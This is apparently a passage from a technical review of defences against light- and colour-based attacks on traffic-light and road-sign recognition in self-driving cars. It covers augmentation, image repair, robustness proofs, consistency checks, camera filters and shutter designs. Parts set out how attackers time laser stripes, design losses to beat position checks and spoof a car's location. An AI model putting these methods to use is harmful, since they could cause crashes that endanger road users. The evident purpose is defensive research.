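| Against small pixel changes | 62.4% | 38.1% | 9.0% |
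| Against small pixel changes and all five others | 60.0% | 51.0% | 38.9% |

As in the earlier tests on CIFAR-10, training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection from hue shifts. The hue attack lowered the accuracy of the network trained this way by 24 percentage points, and that of the ordinary network by 25. The network with the broadest training lost only 9 points, but it started so much lower that it ended with about the same accuracy as the ordinary network. It did better than the ordinary network only when the attack combined several changes.

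### When hue carries the meaning

Adversarial training assumes that the label y stays correct after every colour change in the set Φ. A large hue shift breaks this assumption for a traffic light. If the shift turns a red lamp green and the label stays red, training teaches the model to call a green lamp red.

Hue settles the state of almost every ordinary light. Overall, the colour rule in *AnchorReasoning* agreed with people's labels for 97.81% of lights.

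A simplified example shows how much hue augmentation a traffic light model can tolerate. Suppose red lamps have a hue of 0 degrees on the colour wheel, yellow lamps 60 and green lamps 120, and the program shifts each image by a random angle up to a limit in either direction:

| Limit of the random shift | What the training images teach |
|---|---|
| Below 30 degrees | Each hue still belongs to one colour |
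| 30 to 60 degrees | Some hues carry both the red and the yellow label, or both the yellow and the green |
| Above 60 degrees | Some hues carry both the red and the green label |
| 180 degrees | Every hue is equally common under every label |

In the last row, hue does not help predict the label, so the model does best to ignore it and use only other cues, such as the lamp's position. Real lamps and cameras vary, so the safe limit in practice is lower than 30 degrees.

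One way to avoid the problem is to change the label along with the colour. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters traffic light images in twelve ways. It keeps the label the same when it adds fog, overexposure or other weather and camera effects. When it turns a red light green, it also changes the label to green and flips the housing upside down, so that the lit lamp is in the right place for its new colour.

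The researchers trained four detectors on the Bosch and LISA images and tested them on the altered ones. Mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both finding the lights and labelling them, fell by an average of 39.8%. Adding altered images to the training data raised the score on altered test images by 67.5% and hardly changed it on the original ones. On the LISA images, YOLOv5 trained with all twelve changes scored 0.608 on altered images, almost matching the original detector's 0.615 on unaltered ones.

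This is good evidence that augmentation helps with bad weather and poor exposure, but weaker evidence that it helps against attacks, because none of the twelve changes imitates a coloured beam and nobody searched for the worst setting. The score also doesn't distinguish a red light read as green from a light the detector missed.

Another approach is to train models using only the colour changes that real lighting produces. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) limits the shifts to the range of natural light sources, from reddish to bluish. It tested this on models that first learn from unlabelled images. A model trained with ordinary colour augmentation scored 59.9% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of everyday things, but only 30.0% on a set of flowers, where colour matters more. With the realistic shifts, the scores were 47.3% on CIFAR-100 and 42.8% on the flowers. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*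 (2019) similarly proposes training on typical white-balance errors instead of random colours. Neither method prepares a model for a green laser, because that is not a natural light source.

### A test with robot arms

The clearest test of broad colour augmentation used robot arms, not cars. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) studied vision-language-action models that move an arm according to camera images and a written instruction.

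The researchers began in a simulator, with the model SmolVLA and three sets of tasks from LIBERO, a standard collection. A search program adjusted the colour, brightness, height and width of a spotlight to make the robot arm fail and stray as far as possible from its normal path. They then trained a second version of the model with broad augmentation, which shifted the hue by up to 180 degrees and varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness.

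| Tasks | Training | Success in ordinary light | Success under the worst spotlight | Success on grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | No augmentation | 81.2% | 0% | 0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Broad augmentation | 79.4% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| LIBERO-Object | No augmentation | 89.4% | 0% | 10.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | Broad augmentation | 89.8% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-10 | No augmentation | 58.4% | 0% | 0% |
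| LIBERO-10 | Broad augmentation | 50.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% |

The augmentation protected the model almost perfectly against the spotlight, but the augmented model had stopped using colour. Removing all colour from the images made no real difference to its performance. The simulated tasks rarely require a robot to tell two objects of the same shape apart by colour, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the loss.

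Watanabe and colleagues then ran tests on a real robot arm with two cameras and a coloured spotlight. In one task, the arm had to put a red ball into a black bin, with no other ball present. In the other, it was told to pick up either a red ball or a blue ball of the same shape. They also tested their own training method, ChromaGuard, which varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness as widely as the broad augmentation but never alters hue.

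| Training of SmolVLA | One ball, ordinary light | One ball, under attack | Red or blue ball, ordinary light | Red or blue ball, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 67.5% | 0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Broad augmentation | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

With one ball, the two defences did equally well under attack. With two balls, the model trained with broad augmentation did worse in ordinary light than the undefended model. It succeeded in 39 of 80 trials (48.8%), and in 37 of the 41 failures the arm grasped the ball of the wrong colour, so it did about as well as if it had picked a ball at random. A traffic light model with the same fault would be useless whenever it had to rely on colour.

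ChromaGuard failed in 4 of 80 trials in ordinary light, none because it got the colour wrong. Under attack it failed 9 times, twice because of a colour mistake.

The researchers describe ChromaGuard using the same min-max objective as adversarial training, with Φ limited to changes that preserve hue. In practice, they drew changes at random because searching for the worst one would have taken too much computation. ChromaGuard is therefore a form of colour augmentation.

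In further trials, when the researchers narrowed the ranges for saturation and brightness, success under attack fell from 88.8% to 45.0%. When they stopped varying brightness, it fell to 60.0%. None of these versions picked up the wrong ball in ordinary light, so keeping hue fixed seems to preserve the use of colour, while varying saturation and brightness widely provides the resistance.

A harder task used red and pink balls, which have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness. ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5% of trials in ordinary light and 72.5% under attack, compared with 65.0% and 20.0% for the undefended model. All 11 of ChromaGuard's failures under attack were colour mistakes. Varying saturation in training may have made saturation a less reliable cue, just as varying hue did for hue in the broad augmentation.

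ChromaGuard also can't give a model an ability it lacks. Another model, π0.5, picked the correct ball 47.5% of the time without a defence, and most of its failures were colour mistakes. With ChromaGuard, the rate was 51.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier training is the cause.

### When the attacking light shifts the hue

ChromaGuard never trains on changes of hue, but coloured light can cause them. In the earlier example, a green laser beam changed the lit red lamp from (230, 60, 40) to (254, 240, 70), moving its hue from 6 degrees to 55, close to yellow. The changes in saturation and brightness are within ChromaGuard's ranges, but changing those two properties cannot produce the new hue. The beam also turned the dark lamps green.

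The robot arm still resisted a coloured spotlight, but several features of the test may have helped. The researchers limited the spotlight to red, green and blue and kept it constant during each trial. The cameras' automatic white balance was on, which may have removed some of the tint. The spotlight also fell on coloured objects, and a red ball reflects little blue or green light. Because the light fell on objects, the test is more like projecting light onto a road sign than shining a laser into a camera lens.

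A developer could add small hue shifts to ChromaGuard, but covering the 49-degree shift in the example would require a range well past the 30 degrees at which red and yellow begin to overlap. Training on simulated laser stripes, with the true state of the light as the label, would avoid this mistake. The model could then learn that a green tint across the whole housing is not a green light, as long as something else in the image, such as the position of the brightest lamp, still shows the true state. If the beam makes a red light look exactly like a green one to the camera, no training can help, because the model would have to give two different answers to the same image.

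### Repairing the image first

A carmaker that can't retrain its recognition model can try to clean the images instead, but simple filters work poorly. In the tests of LAMDA on German road signs, MohajerAnsari and colleagues also tried JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Compression raised one network's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on signs with printed stickers but lowered it by 11.8 points on shadowed signs. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered the same network's accuracy on shadowed signs by 12.8 points. Removing fine detail can break up a computed pattern, but a shadow or a patch of coloured light is large and smooth, so these filters leave it in place and blur the sign.

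*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a more ambitious repair system called SafeSign. It uses a neural network to reconstruct the image of a sign that an attacker has marked with light, then passes the repaired image to the unchanged recognition model.

To train the repair network, the researchers needed many pairs of clean and marked signs, so they built another network that adds disturbances to a sign to fool a recognition model. A mask confines each disturbance to certain blocks of the image, and a term in the loss rewards variety so that the network doesn't keep producing the same pattern. The repair network doesn't require information about which kind of lamp or laser an attacker will use.

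The repair network takes several pictures of a sign as input, because a moving car photographs it repeatedly and the light may affect each picture differently. It learns how much weight to give each picture and each colour channel, and combines them into one image. Training rewards the network when the recognition model labels that image correctly.

Cao and colleagues tested SafeSign on three public sets of road signs with three recognition models. They added simulated infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projected patterns to the signs. After SafeSign repaired the signs, the models labelled 94.7% of them correctly on average. They report this as an improvement of 54.8%, apparently in percentage points, which would put accuracy before repair at about 40%. Repairing unmarked signs changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

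They also compared SafeSign with adversarial training. Recognition models trained on all four kinds of light still had 13.8% lower accuracy on average than with SafeSign. The researchers suggest that the marked images made signs of the same type look less alike, and so harder to tell from other types.

These results all come from stored images, and the choice of views may have made the task easier than it would be on a road. SafeSign needed six views to reach its full accuracy, and the researchers picked them at random from images of the same type of sign. If the marks fell in different places, a part of the sign that was marked in one view could be clear in another. A projector, however, marks the same part of the sign in every frame. The views would also be very similar, because six frames at 30 frames per second take a fifth of a second, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves less than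 3 metres in that time.

The attackers in this test also did not adapt to the defence. The researchers marked the signs and then repaired them, whereas a determined attacker would look for marks that survive the repair. *NAPPure* (2025) distinguishes ordinary image restoration, which corrects natural faults such as blur, from repair after an attack, where the fault may be the worst possible.

Similar methods have given partial protection in tests. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) altered road signs to look naturally damaged, then tried two methods that clean an image before classification. Both made the classifier considerably more accurate on the altered signs, but according to the paper, there is still substantial room for improvement.

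Repair is also riskier for traffic lights than for signs. A stop sign is always red, so a network that has learned what stop signs look like can fill in a missing corner. A traffic light may be red or green, and the beam hides which it is. Other views help only if some show the lamp without the beam and the signal hasn't changed between views. Otherwise the network may fill in a convincing lamp of the wrong colour.

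### Proofs that cover every change within a limit

A test can show that an attack fails, but another attack might succeed. A certificate of robustness is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for a particular image. For hue shifts of up to H degrees, it has to show that

score for the correct label − score for any other label > 0

for every shift between −H and H. Trying many shifts is not enough, since there are infinitely many between any two of them.

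Resistance to hue shifts is easy to prove for the simple classifier that subtracts a lamp's mean green value from its mean red value. A red lamp at (0.70, 0.40, 0.40) has a score of 0.30. Shifting its hue towards yellow raises the green value from 0.40 to 0.70, so the score falls linearly and reaches zero at 60 degrees. Shifting it up to 60 degrees the other way changes only the blue value, which does not affect the score. The classifier therefore reports red for every shift below 60 degrees in either direction, and the shifts do not need to be tested one by one.

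Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, extended this reasoning to learned networks. They wrote the hue shift as an extra layer in front of the network, whose only input is the angle of the shift. Existing proof software could then calculate limits on the network's output over a range of angles, and dividing the range into smaller pieces made those limits more precise.

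| Network | Proof that treats pixels separately | Proof with the hue layer | Smallest shift found to cause the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | 0.9° | 139° | 143° |
| German road signs, trained with shifted hues | 0.9° | 144° | 148° |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected network | 0.2° | 58° | 87° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.4° | 108° | 118° |

The older kind of proof gave tiny limits because it allowed each pixel to change independently, including in combinations that no hue shift can produce. With the hue layer, the proven limits for road signs came close to the shifts that caused errors. The proofs for the ordinary sign network covered average changes of 0.44 in saturation and 0.33 in lightness, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

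These limits are surprisingly large, but they are averages over 200 images. Each test also covered only one wrong label, chosen at random, so a smaller shift might have produced a different wrong label. The networks were small, and the sign classifiers were right only 94% to 95% of the time on ordinary images.

For a traffic light classifier, tolerating hue shifts of up to 139 degrees would be a fault, because it would still report red after a lamp had turned green. If a red lamp and a yellow one differ only in hue, by 60 degrees, the limits for the two can't add up to more than 60 degrees. A proof can confirm that a model tolerates a modest tint, but no correct model that relies on colour could be proved to tolerate a full change from red to green.

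Larger networks need a different technique called randomised smoothing. The software classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, it is mathematically guaranteed to withstand any change up to a certain size. *TSS* (2020) adapted the technique to changes in brightness and contrast, among others, partly because attacks using such changes had worked in autonomous driving.

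The guarantees weaken quickly when brightness, contrast and image position change together, as they do in a moving car. In *General Lipschitz* (2023), a model was provably right on 69% of images for brightness shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction, and on 62% when contrast could also vary by 40%. When the image could also move by up to 15 pixels, the figure was 6%, even with the brightness and contrast ranges halved.

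Smoothing can also reduce the accuracy of a model that was not trained for it. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues averaged predictions over noisy copies of American road sign images, one network's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.3% to 27.6%, while a slightly larger network lost almost no accuracy.

The proofs for hue, saturation, brightness and contrast all assume the same change across the whole image. A laser stripe or an infrared spot changes only part of the image, so a model certified this way could still fail against either.

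## Can shape and position catch a false colour?

A coloured beam or printed pattern may change the colour a model detects, but it usually leaves the outline of a sign and the layout of a traffic light unchanged. Software can compare the detected colour with the shape and position, and treat a contradiction as evidence of a fault or an attack.

### A blue stop sign and a green top lamp

A stop sign that appears blue in the camera image still has eight sides and a legible word. Because these two cues contradict the colour, the software can identify the sign correctly as well as detect that something is wrong.

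Shape helps less with round signs. In Germany, a bicycle on a blue disc marks a cycle path, while a bicycle inside a red ring bans cycling. The outline and symbol are nearly the same, so a car cannot use either to detect a false colour.

The top lamp of a vertical traffic light is red, so a green reading from it contradicts its position. With only these two cues, the software can't tell which is wrong. It could brake whenever they disagree, which is safer if the light is red, but an attacker could then stop the car at a green light by disrupting either cue.

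Whether a lamp's position can expose a false colour depends largely on how the software decides which lamp is lit. In the earlier example of a green laser beam, the lit red lamp becomes (254, 240, 70) and the dark lamps become (44, 200, 50). Software that searches for green pixels would find them in the bottom lamp and accept the false colour. If it picked the brightest lamp instead, it would still choose the top one. The brightness formula that Domeke and colleagues used gives the top lamp 231 and the others 156, compared with 95 and 20 without the beam. The top lamp therefore goes from nearly 5 times as bright as the others to about 1.5 times, and a beam strong enough to turn the whole housing white removes the difference.

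### Signals whose position reveals little

The average light in the Bosch images is 23 pixels high, so at twice the distance it would be about 12, with 4 pixels for each lamp. If the detector draws the box more than 2 pixels too high, the centre of the top lamp falls in the middle third of the box, where yellow should be. It falls in the bottom third, where green should be, only if the box is more than 6 pixels too high. Position is therefore a more reliable check on a swap between red and green than on one that involves yellow.

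The order of the lamps in a horizontal housing depends on the country. Red is normally on the left in the United States and on the right in Japan, so the software must account for the local convention and the housing's orientation.

A single flashing beacon has no neighbouring lamp to compare it with. Some signals also show a yellow arrow and a green arrow through the same lens, so position and outline can't distinguish them.

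Attacks that shine a laser on the real green lamp to make it look lit make colour and position agree. A rule that red and green may not be lit together could catch these attacks while the red lamp is on, but not when the signal has lost power.

### Which cue do traffic light models use?

A separate position check is most useful if the recognition model makes little use of position. The attack experiments give only indirect evidence of whether it does. Apollo seems to have relied on colour in the laser tests by Yan and colleagues, but on the position of the glowing lamp in the infrared tests by Bhupathiraju and colleagues.

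The results may differ because Apollo's recogniser falls back on position when the colour is unfamiliar, or because the two experiments used different cameras and different light.

Neither experiment was designed to separate the cues. A direct test would use four versions of the same picture, with a red or green lamp lit at the top or bottom. A model that relies on colour would classify the light as green whenever the lit lamp was green, while one that relies on position would do so whenever the lit lamp was at the bottom.

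Ordinary street images can't be used to test whether a model would catch a false colour from a traffic light's position, because colour and position almost always agree in them. For the same reason, a model can score well in training after learning only colour or only position. The altered images in *TigAug* have the same problem, since the program flips the light's housing whenever it swaps red and green, so colour and position still agree.

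### A detector that learned to read one word

Road signs offer more cues than traffic lights, and a program can state the rules that link them. Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2023), in *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving*, built a stop-sign detector that learns such a rule from examples:

1. Standard image-processing software removes the background, finds the sign's colours and outline, and reads any words or numbers.
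2. The program records the results as facts. One stop sign, for instance, was red and white, had eight sides and carried a word close to "stop".
3. A method called inductive logic programming searches for a rule that covers the stop signs and excludes the other signs.

The researchers tried two learning programs. The first needed one image of a stop sign and one of another sign to find a rule that classified all the remaining images correctly, and the second needed eight of each.

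Both programs learned the same rule, that a sign is a stop sign if it contains a word that closely matches "stop". The rule doesn't use colour or shape, because the word alone was enough to separate the stop signs from the others in the training images. A false colour can't change the answer as long as the word stays legible, but the rule can't be used to detect one either.

Chaghazardi and colleagues compared the rule with a neural network on stored images of signs altered by two published attacks, RP2 and AdvCam:

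| Images of stop signs | Neural network | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 100% |
| RP2, subtle pattern | 0% | 100% |
| RP2, graffiti pattern | 0% | 100% |
| RP2, abstract stickers | 6.6% | 100% |
| AdvCam, artificial stains | 66.6% | 100% |

The perfect score is weak evidence that the rule would stop an attacker who knows it. Both attacks target neural networks that classify the whole sign, and the researchers did not test an attack on the text reader. A word also needs only three letters in common with "STOP" to match, so "SHOP" would pass, but a real stop sign with two letters covered would fail.

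### Weighing cues that may be wrong

A strict rule gives the wrong answer whenever the detector it depends on does. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, give each cue a weight instead. Their system, KEMLP, takes an ordinary sign-recognition network as its main model and adds weaker detectors for features such as the shape and content of a sign. Two kinds of rule link these detectors to the answer:

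- In a sufficient rule, the cue implies the sign. If a sign reads "STOP", it is a stop sign.
- In a necessary rule, the sign implies the cue. If a sign is a stop sign, it has eight sides.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sign is a stop sign, KEMLP's calculation comes down to a score:

score = b + w₀m + sum of wᵢsᵢ − sum of wⱼ(1 − sⱼ).

Here m is 1 if the main model outputs yes and −1 if it outputs no. Each sᵢ is 1 if a sufficient cue is present and 0 otherwise, and each sⱼ is the same for a necessary cue. The w values are weights and b is a constant. The score rises when a sufficient cue is present and falls when a necessary cue is missing. KEMLP outputs yes if the score is above zero.

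The same arithmetic could work for a traffic light, although the researchers tested only signs. Suppose b is zero and the main model's classification of green has a weight of 1.5. A lit bottom lamp is a necessary cue for green, with a weight of 2.5. If the top lamp is lit instead, the score is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, and the system rejects the green. If the position cue had a weight of only 1, the score would be 0.5, and the system would accept the false green.

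KEMLP learns its weights using labelled examples and an assumption about how common attacks are. A detector that remains more accurate under attack can receive more weight.

Gürel and colleagues also prove that adding detectors helps under certain conditions. In their simplest case, the main model is always right on ordinary images and always wrong under attack. There are n detectors of each kind. Each gives its signal with probability α when it should and with probability ε when it shouldn't. The accuracy of the whole system is then at least

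1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²).

With α at 0.8 and ε at 0.2, this guarantees 51% with one detector of each kind and 97% with five.

The proof assumes that the detectors make independent errors, given the true sign and whether an attack is under way. This is doubtful for coloured light, because one beam can spoil the colour, outline and lettering in the same image, and five detectors that always fail together are no more reliable than one.

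The experiments used stored images of 12 kinds of German sign, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. For the sticker attack, the researchers replaced the German stop signs with American ones.

| Test | Main model alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs without stickers | 100% | 100% |
| Stop signs with computed stickers | 5% | 87.5% |
| Ordinary images of all 12 signs | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Pixel changes of up to 8 of 255 steps | 43.1% | 71.8% |
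| Pixel changes of up to 32 steps | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Altered contrast | 57.6% | 72.4% |

KEMLP's largest gain was against the stickers, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by only about one percentage point. However, all the rates in the sticker experiment are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have used only 40 images.

The researchers also used different assumptions about how common attacks are for different kinds of test, which a car on the road could not do. When they used the same assumption across 46 attacks, KEMLP still did better than the networks alone.

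In the sticker and pixel tests, the attacker knew the main model but did not target the other detectors. Some of those detectors have no usable gradient, so the researchers couldn't run the standard white-box attack on the whole system. Instead, they trained a network to imitate the system and attacked that network. None of the tests in the table changed only a sign's colour, so they don't measure how well KEMLP would catch a false colour.

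### Size, texture and behaviour

Some physical properties are harder to fake than a pattern on a surface. The defence in *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) checks a road user's label against its size, surface texture, movement and interactions with others nearby. The researchers left out colour because objects of the same kind come in many colours.

PhySense estimates a three-dimensional box around each object in the camera image. It then calculates how well each possible label fits the object's size, texture and movement. To account for interactions between objects, it links them in a graph called a conditional random field and searches for the set of labels with the best total score. An object that keeps a steady distance behind a vehicle, for example, is unlikely to be a pedestrian. If an object's resulting label differs from the recognition model's, PhySense reports an attack and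 proposes its own label.

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense with computed patches and simulated projections on bicycles, buses, pedestrians, cars and trucks, using two public driving datasets and a simulator. It detected more than 99% of the false labels in every test and corrected more than 98%. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.2% of correct labels. Many of its errors confused cars with trucks, which matters little for driving.

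All the cues contributed. The full system corrected 98.3% of false labels, while the version without the size cue corrected only 70.2% and the version without the movement cue 83.3%.

The researchers then put printed patches, screens and projected patterns on real vehicles and filmed them with a Tesla Model 3's cameras. PhySense corrected slightly fewer labels than in the earlier tests, partly because passing objects blocked the view. The Tesla only recorded the video, so these tests don't show how a car using the defence would drive.

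The study did not include traffic lights or signs, and most of its cues would not help against a red-to-green attack, because a traffic light has the same size and texture in both states and doesn't move. The behaviour of other road users might still help. A green reading is suspicious if cars in the same lane are stopping and other traffic is crossing ahead, but there is no such evidence at an empty junction.

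### False signs that pass a check

A shape detector can help an attacker if the system uses it only to decide where to look. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) attacked a system that searches video frames for circles and passes each one to a network trained on German signs. The system rejects a circle if the network isn't confident about its label. This usually excludes round logos, because the network labels them with low confidence and the label changes with the viewing angle.

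The researchers altered logos, and designed round signs of their own, so that the network would give them a chosen label with high confidence. They also altered pictures of real road signs. They printed two examples of each and drove towards them at about 16 kilometres per hour with a camera behind the windscreen.

| Poster | Detected frames with the chosen label |
|---|---|
| Altered road sign | 95.74% |
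| Custom round sign | 95.24% |
| Altered logo | 56.60% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 95%, which is wrong for the logos in the driving test. The percentages also exclude frames in which the system did not detect the poster.

The network classified one custom sign, which read "Hello, World", as a stop sign with a confidence of 1.0. The sign was round and lacked the word "STOP", so a rule checking either its shape or its text would have rejected it. The system used shape to find the sign but never compared the shape with the label.

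More recent attacks can also fool a consistency check. Ma and colleagues tested the generated pictures that production cars had displayed as road signs against ContraNet, a defence that looks for a mismatch between what an image appears to show and the features behind the model's label. ContraNet caught the pictures without text but missed those with text, even though people might not be able to read the words. The researchers gave no detection rates for this result.

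They also tried three defences that search an image for adversarial patches:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Real signs still detected |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | 58% | Not reported |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

NutNet stopped the most attacks, but it also hid nearly all the real signs, so it would be useless in a car. Ma and colleagues attribute these failures to the natural look of the attack pictures, which differ little from harmless ones.

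An explicit rule that a stop sign must have eight sides and the word "STOP" might do better. When the researchers left a stop sign's shape, colour, word and pattern out of the description they gave the image generator, the pictures still fooled the detector 54% of the time, but only 16% of people's answers identified them as stop signs. The rule should reject many such pictures. The researchers similarly suggest giving text more weight in models, so that an attacker has to include a readable word, which people would recognise too.

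A traffic light has no word to read, so the equivalent rule would have to use the position of the lit lamp.

### When the attacker knows about the check

To get past such a rule, an attacker has to falsify the colour and the position in the same frames. On a stored image, the attacker can add a second term to the loss:

loss = loss for "green" + λ × loss for "bottom lamp lit".

The factor λ (lambda) sets the balance between the two goals. If both detectors have usable gradients, projected gradient descent can optimise both goals together, so the check may add little protection against an attacker who can alter every pixel.

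On a road, the second goal is harder to reach. An attacker can use light to brighten the bottom lamp but can't switch off the top one, so the bottom lamp has to outshine it. A laser stripe across the whole housing brightens both lamps. A stripe across only the bottom lamp might work, but a partial stripe makes the detector less likely to find the traffic light.

With weighted cues, the attacker only needs to fool enough detectors to raise the total score above zero. In the traffic light example, fooling the position detector raises the score from −1 to 1.5.

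Yu and colleagues tested attackers who knew how PhySense worked. Parts of PhySense have no gradient, so the attackers had to search by trial and error. 12.0% of their patterns got past the defence at least once when they targeted the texture and movement cues, and 7.0% did when they guided the search with the final outputs of PhySense and the recognition model. An attempt to exploit labels carried over from earlier frames never worked.

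Most of the patterns failed because the two systems did not give the same wrong label consistently over time. The researchers warn that an attacker with much more time and computing power could still succeed.

If the software skips the position check whenever it can't make out the housing, an attacker can disable the check with glare that hides the housing, instead of faking the light's position. A designer can prevent this by making the software reject any green light whose position in the housing isn't visible, but the car would then also stop at some real green lights at night, when the camera may record only a glow.

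## Which protections lie outside the recognition model?

A position check works on an image that the attacker may already have altered. Engineers can also change the camera so that less of the attacker's light reaches the image, or give the car other ways to find out what a signal is showing. Each of these protections stops some attacks, but most also introduce something new that an attacker can target.

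### Filters on cameras and films on signs

Kühr and colleagues tested an infrared-blocking filter by filming their spinning infrared display with and without it, using the same type of sensor and changing nothing else. Two networks misclassified the sign in every unfiltered image but classified every filtered image correctly, with an average confidence of about 93%.

The filter protects any recognition model, but it has to block the right wavelengths. The display's LEDs emit light at 860 nanometres, while most of the infrared lasers used to attack lamps and signs emitted at about 780. A filter that blocks only light beyond 800 nanometres would block the display's light but not those lasers. No such filter can stop a green laser, because the camera needs green light to recognise a green lamp.

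Zimmer and colleagues consider filters impractical because they cost money and remove information that helps at night and with lane markings. Losing that information is a reasonable objection for a camera used for every task, but a weaker one for a camera that only reads traffic lights, which produce their own light. On cost, Zimmer and colleagues note that Tesla sold more than 600,000 cars in the United States in 2023, each with several cameras, but give no price for a filter. Consumer cameras routinely include one, so cost alone seems a poor reason to leave it out of a new car. Adding filters to cars already on the road is harder, as Kühr and colleagues acknowledge.

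Zimmer and colleagues also mention experimental sensors that imitate an infrared-blocking filter by day and stay sensitive to infrared at night. These would improve daytime colours but leave the car exposed to infrared attacks after dark, when such attacks need the least power.

The alternative is to protect the sign with a film that absorbs infrared light. Zimmer and colleagues tried several films on a 20 km/h speed limit sign, but the films made the sign considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light. They report no recognition rates, so it isn't clear whether a better film would solve the problem. Road authorities would also have to cover every sign, whereas a filter protects a car wherever it goes.

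### Changing the shutter

The laser stripe depends on the camera exposing its rows in a predictable order. Yan and colleagues propose either exposing the rows in a random order or keeping the usual order but starting each frame at a random row. They simulated only the random order.

Suppose a sensor has 1,088 rows, a traffic light covers 23 of them, and a flash colours 100. A well-timed flash covers the whole light if the sensor has an ordinary rolling shutter, but if the rows are read in random order, the coloured rows are scattered over the image and on average only about two of them cross the light. Yan and colleagues saw this scattering in a simulation and conclude that the attack would no longer work.

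Exposing the rows in random order might distort moving objects. If the camera starts a new row every 30 microseconds, two neighbouring rows could be exposed up to 33 milliseconds apart. A car crossing at 50 kilometres per hour moves 45 centimetres in that time, so its outline would look ragged, and a detector might miss it.

Starting each frame's exposure at a random row leaves the picture almost intact, with a single break where the last row exposed meets the first. The stripe also stays intact, but it moves in every frame. In the example, it would cover the whole light in about 7% of frames, and in five consecutive frames about once in 500,000 attempts. An attacker could use a stripe half the height of the image, which would cover the light in 48% of frames and in five consecutive frames in 2.5% of attempts. But a stripe that large makes the detector more likely to fail to detect the light.

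A global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, would prevent stripes altogether. Most camera sensors of this kind use a rolling shutter because they can't read out all their rows at the same time.

None of these designs stops a steady beam, which tints every row regardless of the order in which the sensor exposes them. They also don't stop attacks that use a poster or a laser-lit lamp, because the camera records these accurately.

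### Agreement over several frames

A car can wait until several frames agree before it accepts a green light. Suppose a model misreads a red light as green in 30% of frames, and the errors are independent. The chance that five particular frames in a row are all wrong is

0.3⁵ = 0.00243,

or about 1 in 400. This overstates the protection, because a camera that records 30 frames per second takes 90 frames in a three-second approach, and the run of five can start almost anywhere. The chance of at least one such run is about 14%.

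Requiring more frames would quickly reduce this risk if the errors really were independent. A steady attack makes them depend on each other, because the same poster or beam affects every frame. In all three rows of this table, the model is wrong in 30% of frames on average:

| How the errors occur | Five particular frames all wrong | Twenty particular frames all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 0.24% | About 1 in 29 billion |
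| After a wrong frame, the next is wrong 95% of the time | 24% | 11% |
| The attack fools every frame of an approach or none | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, waiting for more frames doesn't help at all. Some attacks come close to that case. For example, the infrared pattern by Zimmer and colleagues caused the model to give the same false label in almost every frame of a video.

Requiring recognition results to agree over time works better against an attack that flickers, such as a laser stripe that drifts across the image. It would also work well when combined with a random starting row, which turns a steady stripe into an intermittent one.

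Checking that five frames agree takes a sixth of a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 2.3 metres. A designer can avoid losing this braking distance by requiring agreement only for green and acting on red at once, but a few false red frames would then be enough to make the car brake.

### Several lights and several cameras

Many junctions show the signal for a lane on more than one light, and the ATLAS research car resisted a poster placed under one light by using the others. Extra lights don't necessarily help against a laser aimed at the camera, because the laser produces a stripe across the full width of the image, which can colour several lights that hang at the same height.

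A second camera is a better protection against that laser, because the attacker has to hit two lenses and match the timing of both cameras. If one camera records 30 frames per second and the other 25, pulses timed for the faster camera would put a narrow stripe in the same place in every frame it records, but in only one of every five frames from the slower one, so the two cameras' outputs would soon differ.

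A second, identical camera would not expose a poster or a falsely lit lamp, because both cameras would record the same wrong colour. If only one camera had an infrared-blocking filter, a magenta glow caused by infrared light would appear in only one image, which could reveal the attack. The car would still have an unfiltered camera for use at night. These are deductions from how the attacks work, as Yan and colleagues tested five cameras, but only one at a time.

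Adding a camera also gives an attacker who only wants to stop the car another lens to blind.

### Maps and the region-of-interest attack

A stored map reveals when an attack has hidden or invented a traffic light, but it can't show a light's current colour. Zimmer and colleagues also mention that map data are often missing or outdated for new roads, indoor sites and construction zones.

The car also uses the map to decide where to look, which creates a weakness. In *Fooling Perception via Location* (2021), Tang, Shen and Chen made Apollo run a red light in a simulator by giving it a false location and leaving the camera image unaltered.

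Apollo uses the map and the car's estimated position to place the region of interest, and selects the detected light closest to the expected point. If the position estimate is wrong, Apollo searches the wrong part of the image.

A sideways error in the car's estimated position matters most. For a light 40 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right, an estimate one metre too far left shifts the light's expected direction by about 1.4 degrees. An estimate one metre too far forward shifts it sideways by only about 0.1 degrees.

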